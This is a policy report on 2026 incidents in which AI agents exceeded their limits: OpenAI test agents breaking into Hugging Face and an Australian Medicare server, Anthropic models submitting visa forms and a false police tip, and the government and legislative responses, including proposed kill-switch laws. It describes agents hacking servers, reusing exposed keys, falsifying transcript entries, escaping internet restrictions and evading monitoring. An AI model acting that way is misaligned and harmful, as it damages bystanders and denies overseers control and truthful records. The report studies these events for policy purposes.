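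Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that he and his colleagues had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. A less capable attacker, or one whose owner kept quiet, might have gone unidentified for much longer.

The attack on Hugging Face ended because the company expelled the agents and rebuilt the affected machines, and because many of the agents' test runs finished early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Other OpenAI agents kept working inside OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI began shutting the tests down that day, about six days after Hugging Face had expelled the agents from its systems.

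A government investigator would have depended on OpenAI's records to establish any of this, and agents had tampered with some of them. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

### What the federal agencies knew

Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch, according to a Reuters source quoted in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. The FBI therefore seems to have known of an attack by an unidentified AI when OpenAI did not yet know that it was involved. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI opened a formal investigation, and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI said that Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but would not specify them.

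No published account says that the FBI helped to identify or stop the agents. The FBI's usual job is to find the culprit, but in this case OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue's strong belief that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and notes that Hugging Face had not said whether it would withdraw its complaint. A prosecutor would have had a difficult case either way, since hacking offences generally require intent.

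CISA has no documented role in the July response, and the NSA has none at any stage. CISA's only relevant step came on 27 August, when, according to Forkast, it added two flaws named in OpenAI's report to its catalogue of software weaknesses that attackers are known to use. Forkast calls this the first federal acknowledgement that AI agents are exploiting such flaws. A catalogue entry is weak evidence of that, because its purpose is to get a flaw fixed, whoever has used it.

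OpenAI's description of its response mentions lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, the outside researchers and the affected firms, but no government agency. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had asked the company whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any other agency. OpenAI named none in its reply of 31 August, as Casar (2026) complained in a letter two days later. OpenAI employees did speak to Senator Mark Warner after the announcement, and a spokesperson promised to give the technical report to the relevant authorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. But there is no public sign that any agency was told in time to affect the outcome.

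### What Washington did

In the first days, the White House's only reported response was that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was "monitoring" the situation. By the following week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

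In early August the administration met the leading laboratories to discuss a framework under which they would submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that officials decided not to publish the framework, the names of the participating companies or the criteria for choosing models. The 30-day period matches Trump's June executive order, so this was presumably the voluntary scheme already in preparation before the break-in. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that month that the order was designed to avoid being regulatory (CyberScoop, 2026). He argued that prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours and that industry and government needed a flexible way to share information (CIO Dive).

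Congress was busier, with two House bills appearing on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The other would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. In September two more House members announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. None of these could pass quickly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the House was leaving after the week of 14 September until the midterm elections were over, and that Speaker Mike Johnson had said AI legislation could not be rushed.

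Members also asked questions, with mixed success:

- On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly requested a briefing from OpenAI.
- On 10 August Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their logs and a fuller account. Neither company released the logs, and Casar called both replies insufficient. He also wanted to know about reported cases of monitoring systems being disconnected during earlier OpenAI tests, which the company had neither confirmed nor denied.
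- On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to Altman. The senator cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing, and new evidence that its agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate.

Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry was the most formal of these congressional efforts. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew that agents were misbehaving, and objected that its published report left out details. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October and asked for a wide range of internal documents.

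The states moved sooner. A coalition of them wrote to OpenAI in August, and Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation that month.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so something other than the break-in must have prompted it.

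Washington used the two mildest options open to a government: it watched, and it demanded information. Most of the demands came from legislators and state officials, who cannot directly stop a model.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI took the stricter steps itself. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved and locking away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

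OpenAI also slowed its wider research. On 18 August the company said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to an agent that had again got round its internet restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to agents probing US government websites.

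Under new OpenAI rules, staff are also supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system knowing exactly what these agents had done, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

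All of this was voluntary. OpenAI had commercial reasons for it, and a company with less at stake might have done less. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market flotation, and Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the company was also seeking government approval to release its most powerful model.

### Similar breaches elsewhere

Anthropic had four incidents of its own. Casar complained that the company had not told him how often its models had acted outside their permitted area in the past year, or whether it had informed any government body.

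Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran into the problem too. It disclosed in August that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

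### Why there was no shutdown order

Judged by harm alone, the July break-in was a stronger case for an order than Amazon's June report. OpenAI's agents had broken into a company, whereas the report described something people might do with Fable 5.

The most convincing reason for the difference is that OpenAI was already doing what an order would have required. Officials say they turned to export law in June only after Anthropic had refused to withdraw or fix its model. OpenAI blocked the test the day it discovered its part in the attack, and had shut down most of the work with those models by the time the White House briefing became public. Still, officials were relying a good deal on OpenAI's word. The company had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and each time had let its tests continue or resume. The version it found on 29 July suggests that on 23 July even OpenAI did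 not know everywhere the models were running, and no agency is known to have checked.

It also mattered that the main model was unreleased, because the June order had withdrawn a product from the public and this model had never been available to the public. But the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial. OpenAI could answer that its customers get a version with full safeguards, although Anthropic had said much the same of Fable 5. Export law can also reach an unreleased model, at least on the government's reading. Lutnick's letter had covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a similar letter could have restricted an internal model at any laboratory that employs foreigners.

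Officials may have had a quieter way to put pressure on OpenAI, because the company wanted their approval for its next model, which was still unreleased. Axios described the model Altman was promoting as the one that had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Withholding approval would therefore not have stopped that prototype, but it could have pushed the company to improve its controls. There is no public evidence on whether officials used this pressure.

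Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Congress had agreed on no federal framework for AI, which left officials with state laws and general statutes. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act clearly thought that a power was missing. This gap made an order harder to write, but it does not explain why nobody seems to have tried, since the law was also a poor fit in June and the administration stretched it then.

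The administration's general dislike of slowing AI down, which many critics would point to instead, cannot explain why it took Fable 5 offline a month before the break-in but did not interfere after it. On 14 September Trump dismissed the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". But he was answering AI executives who had called for a slower pace, two months after the break-in, so the remark is weak evidence of the administration's reasons in July.

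The officials' fears may explain more of the response. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a remarkable about-face in the White House after Mythos appeared, from deregulation to concern that hackers and foreign intelligence services would get hold of a powerful tool. The Hugging Face agents served no foreign state, and the incident could look like a failure of one company's security. Cairncross took a similar view of AI in September, when he said that it had exposed decades-old weaknesses rather than created new problems. If other officials agreed, they had less reason to act against a model that had strayed by itself than against one that spies might use.

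The government may have favoured OpenAI, given Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and OpenAI's readiness to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Two cases are too few to tell whether it favours one company or any company that cooperates. That would take a case in which a laboratory on good terms with the White House refused to stop a straying agent, and OpenAI did not refuse.

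## AI agents in government systems in Australia and the United States

The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a private company. During tests and training in 2025 and 2026, AI agents also entered or misused government computer systems in Australia and the United States. The known damage was slight in every case, but the governments seem to have learned what had happened from the companies that ran the agents.

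### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a public website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site.

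The agent discovered that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the site's public interface, without an account or password. It listed files, read parts of the server's internal programs and settings, and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw internal file names and aggregate statistics that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent broke into the server to answer a desk research question, whereas the Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test.

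OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on 11 or 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent at 2.42 a.m. to a mailbox where members of the public report flaws. OpenAI attributed the last month of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

Staff at Services Australia first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email was sent. The Australian government also lost time, although its staff had some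 excuse, because researchers use such mailboxes for routine bug reports and a company that has itself broken into a government server would normally be expected to telephone.

### What Australia did about it

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

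The government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, whether to refer the matter to the police, and whether the law was suited to such AI systems. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion. Agencies carried out a rapid review. TechRadar listed three more bodies that the agent might have affected: the health institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department.

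A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. OpenAI had the evidence and considerable control over when the public would hear of the breach, and the messages show that government staff had worried it would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

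By early December, the main change planned was a dedicated AI safety law, which the government intended to introduce in 2027. The breach had strengthened the case for it. There was no public sign of charges against OpenAI or restrictions on its products. Australia had few good ways to apply pressure to OpenAI. It could have restricted ChatGPT at home, as Italy did in 2023, but this would have hurt Australian users and done little about an internal agent that no customer had used.

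### OpenAI's agents on American government websites

On 25 September, two days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI said it had contacted dozens of organisations whose websites its agents might have used improperly. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that OpenAI had found agents getting round access controls, using passwords and keys that people had accidentally exposed online, entering text that a server treated as a command, opening internal files, and posting unwanted material on other people's sites.

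Three federal bodies came up in the accounts that followed:

- At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, an agent collected public information and republished it on an unrelated web page, which nobody had asked it to do.
- At the Census Bureau, agents reached publicly available information.
- At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, codes that let software request data, but gathered only public information.

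The SEC said that no non-public information had been accessed, and the Education Department found no evidence that its website or databases had been affected. The most serious allegation, which remains unconfirmed, came from Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

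An OpenAI spokesperson said government sites came up often because models treat them as reliable sources. This makes a hostile motive less likely, but it also means that agents will keep visiting government servers during ordinary research tasks.

Outsiders had noticed some of this behaviour before OpenAI's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff had found OpenAI's agents searching the open web for exposed keys and reusing them.

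OpenAI paused training in late September, within hours of its disclosure. President Trump, by contrast, told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The federal response at this stage consisted mostly of agencies confirming they had lost nothing.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described similar incidents, some involving federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it named none of the organisations, partly at their request.

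According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), the State Department identified itself as the agency involved, and a department official said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 temporary visa applications through the department's live website. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. The official dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, citing The New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. If the official is right, most of the applications had been in the department's systems for more than 13 months before Anthropic told anyone.

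In an example from Anthropic, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model found the real form and submitted it. Anthropic did not say which agency received the form.

In the Philadelphia case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the model's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone. The site's spam filter stopped the tip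 before it reached investigators.

Other cases looked more like hacking. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation. Mythos 5 accessed public data without paying the fee that a state agency charges for it. Anthropic considered all of these incidents much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

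### The demand that companies report incidents

The new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day, saying that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this a critical national security obligation that was "not optional". According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the force also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

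No law appears to have backed the demand. The Force specified no penalties and did not define "immediately". Its leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the first official meeting, on 15 October. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the Force's vice chairs, still had to build the system through which companies would report.

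On 17 October Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that the statement of 9 October had not created one. Clayton also pointed to the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in late September, but its commitments are voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding".

Existing American breach laws are of limited help because they generally require notification from the organisation that lost the data, not from a company whose software entered that organisation's system. The FTC probably came closest to making a legal threat. Its spokesman publicised the demand, and it was already investigating the AI companies. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it might have a case against a company that promised to report incidents and then hid one. After the June export order,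 companies had good reason to comply whether or not the obligation was enforceable.

### Who noticed the intrusions

The Philadelphia dates below come from the police, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the authorities heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11–12 August | 10 September | 84 days |
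| SEC, Census Bureau and Education Department sites | Summer 2026 | Not published | By late September | Unknown |
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026, on the official's account | Late September 2026 | 8–9 October | More than 13 months for the earliest |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |

No government body is known to have discovered any of these incidents itself. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre but learned of the breach from an email. The Philadelphia filter worked, but the police did not know that the spam had come from an AI until Anthropic told them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

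Most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came before the developer discovered the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 30 to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and another nine to report it. A rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have saved only a month in Australia and about a week in Philadelphia, so companies would also need to be required to look for such incidents.

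Much of this activity was hard for the authorities to detect because it resembled ordinary use. A visa form submitted by an agent arrives through the same page as any other visa form. The state agency whose data Mythos 5 obtained gives an access token to every visitor to its public dashboard, and the model used one to query the database directly. The agency's records might show an unusual request, but only the developer has the transcript showing what the model was trying to do. Both companies had transcripts but found these cases only when they reviewed old runs. Anthropic began its review in July with its cybersecurity tests and later extended it to ordinary tasks on the web.

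This also limits what anyone can infer from the list, which contains only incidents that two companies looked for, found and decided to disclose. Another developer might have had just as many incidents but kept poorer records or chosen not to disclose them.

### How states treat spies and criminals

Governments have a familiar set of responses to a hostile intrusion. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies. In April 2021 the United States publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds intrusions, which had reached several federal departments. It also imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff. Australia first used its cyber sanctions in January 2024, against a Russian man it held responsible for the theft of data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of the insurer Medibank.

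Albanese named OpenAI, but neither country has taken any of the harsher measures. This may partly be a matter of time, since the Medibank sanctions came 15 months after the breach. The small scale of the harm is also part of the reason. But the usual measures are poorly suited to an intruder that is a company whose product has malfunctioned.

Intent is an obstacle to prosecution, as it would have been after the Hugging Face break-in. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give police a false report, but Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the statute applies to "a person". Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable" but said only that it raised questions about whether OpenAI's agent had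 broken the law.

Clayton's position was simpler, and closer to the law on defective products than to criminal law: "If your product does that, you are responsible." This avoids arguments about what an AI can intend, but leaves open how much the company should pay and whether a developer that took reasonable precautions should pay as much as a careless one.

The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent also needs help from the company behind the agent. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to "get in there" and help the affected organisations patch their systems. No government would ask Russian intelligence for such help after a Russian intrusion. Expelling the company, or excluding it from government work, could remove the people who best understand what the agent did.

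Punishment could also make incidents harder to detect. The evidence here came from the developers' own searches, and heavy penalties for what they found would give them a reason to search less. A state loses little information by punishing a foreign spy it found without such help. Penalising late or incomplete reports more heavily than the incidents themselves would reduce the risk that developers search less, and the Force's warning about delayed notification is broadly consistent with this approach. But the authorities would then need a way to find out what a company had left out, such as inspectors with access to its transcripts.

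## The AI Kill Switch Act and the legal power to order a shutdown

A shutdown order is a government instruction to a company to stop running an AI system or withdraw it from users. In the summer of 2026, no American statute gave officials a general power to issue one, and two House bills introduced on 23 July would fill that gap. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an AI has misbehaved, while the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce order one based on the risk of a catastrophe.

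### What the Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Department of Homeland Security would carry it out through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and again every year.

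By the same deadline, CISA would have to make rules obliging each company to keep the technical means to:

- stop the system from producing answers;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds the ability to "throttle" a system. The bill itself lists slowing a system down only among the milder measures that CISA must consider including in its rules, along with disabling a single ability and moving essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Companies would take these steps on evidence of a credible risk, before anything had gone wrong.

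A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
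- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a covered incident has already occurred. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could suspend only one group of accounts. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance and may inspect the company's premises.

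The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but has to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary has not decided within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that corrects a trivial or technical breach within 30 days of discovering it would pay nothing.

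### Where the bills stood in December 2026

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In late October, the *AI Kill Switch Act* page of PRIA, a legislation tracker, listed 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wanted the House to pass the bill before the old Congress ended on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because Democrats won both chambers in November and elected him to their fourth-ranking House post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities would not be enough to override a presidential veto on party votes alone.

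The FRONTIER Act had also stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By the end of November, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill, and he had not agreed to her changes. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

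### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face break-in

Lieu and Moran cited the July break-in as an example of what their bill is for, but the bill's text is hard to apply to the break-in.

An official would first have to show that OpenAI was a covered company. Its older commercial models almost certainly earned far more than $500 million in 2025. But the bill requires both the revenue and the offer to outsiders to involve "such technology", and the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never sold. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. That reading would exclude the prototype and leave only GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part and had no sales in 2025 because it first reached outside users in June 2026. The wording also allows a looser reading, in which OpenAI qualifies through its older models and any other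 system it runs is then covered if the computing cost enough.

The official would next need a covered incident. Nobody died, and there is no sign of $100 million in damage. The loss-of-control clause fits much better, since nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to break into another company. Some agents also falsified entries in their transcripts, which could count as concealment.

The exclusion for structured testing is the biggest obstacle. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the break-in may not qualify for an order because it happened during an internal evaluation. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says the Act would not cover it.

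The exclusion may not cover this incident, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. The exclusion presumably exists so that companies can provoke bad behaviour safely, which is no reason to excuse an attack on a bystander. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a test run. The government seems to have the better argument, but a company facing $20 million a day would probably litigate.

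The bill fits this case poorly because its sponsors did not write it with the case in mind. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The sponsors kept the testing exclusion when they introduced the bill. CISA could fix the definitions of company and technology in its yearly update, but it could not change the definition of an incident, so closing that gap would take another act of Congress.

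If the bill had been in force and covered everything, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, because it learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That was more than three weeks after the attack began. If the reporting period had started with the first alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, the second day of the attack. Either way, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. It could still have helped with the aftermath, because CISA's inspectors would have had the authority to look for the version of the model that OpenAI found still running on 29 July.

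### Applying it to Fable 5

The bill would have been even less useful against Fable 5 in June. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and the model then did what they asked. None of the four incidents covers a person misusing a system that follows instructions. Amazon's work also looks a lot like red-teaming.

The revenue test is also a problem for new models. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had earned nothing from that model in the previous calendar year. If CISA applied the test model by model, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, including the months when people know least about what it can do.

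Lieu nevertheless uses the episode to argue for his bill, writing that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He is right about the instrument, but officials with the same worry would still have had to use it even if his bill had been law, because the bill addresses a different danger.

### The FRONTIER Act and the European Commission's powers

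The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to covering both events. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to be helping someone make a weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight.

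These orders can apply to any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever it earns. They could therefore have covered OpenAI's prototype, and section 8 has no exclusion for testing. The Secretary would have had to argue that the agents might soon do a billion dollars' worth of damage, far more than they did. With Fable 5, he could have cited its help with cyber weapons. The Act excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another such AI model. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could write the same exploit might therefore not have been enough for the exclusion to apply.

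The procedure is more elaborate than the Kill Switch Act's. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with new findings. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the order provides otherwise, later models trained largely on that model's outputs.

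Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out another improvised order based on such a risk, but it might not rule out one that cited espionage, as the June letter did. Section 8 might also block some orders under the Kill Switch Act, so Congress would have to reconcile the bills if it passed both.

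Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission may first hold talks with the company and can make binding any commitments the company offers. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, after both American episodes.

| | Kill Switch Act (proposed) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | EU AI Act (in force) |
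|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Necessary and appropriate to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| Unreleased models | Unclear | Covered | Mostly outside the Act |
| Time limit | None stated | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None stated |
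| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission's trigger is the loosest of the three, but its power is over access to the European market. It could have made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from European customers without affecting American ones. It could have done little about agents that an American company was testing internally, because the EU AI Act mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market.

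### What American law already allows

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the usual basis for sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat, he can block transactions and freeze property. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. The act might work against a Chinese laboratory selling access to its model in the United States. It is a poor fit for an American company's model that goes wrong in Virginia, unless lawyers can base the order on the interest of a foreign investor or customer. The act also protects personal communications and the exchange of informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on those exceptions when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and an AI company could make the same argument about a chatbot's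 answers.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 looks closer to a shutdown power. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can close or take control of wire communication facilities. His powers over radio also apply in other national emergencies. No president has used the section to close part of the internet. An AI that had escaped by itself would not obviously amount to a threat of war, and a data centre full of AI chips may not count as a communications facility. Cutting cables would also leave the model running on its own machines and disconnect hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to fix the problem.

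Export controls took two models offline in June, but only by treating ordinary use as a transfer to foreigners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) records that members of Congress from both parties questioned the order's legal basis. A company that could verify its users' nationality and kept foreign employees away from the model could have continued serving Americans. An agent that breaks into one American company's servers from another's may not have exported anything.

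The president also has the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct companies to give government orders priority and helps him collect information about industry. Congress designed it to make companies produce things, so it would be a doubtful legal basis for ordering one to stop.

### The White House's voluntary alternative

Trump has preferred promises to statutes. Fortune (2026) reports that he postponed his AI order in May because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. By October he had ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders were asking for it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. His own Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 offline in June, so he seems to object more to standing rules than to intervention. Without a statute, officials can still act against a particular company, and they have fewer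 procedures to follow.

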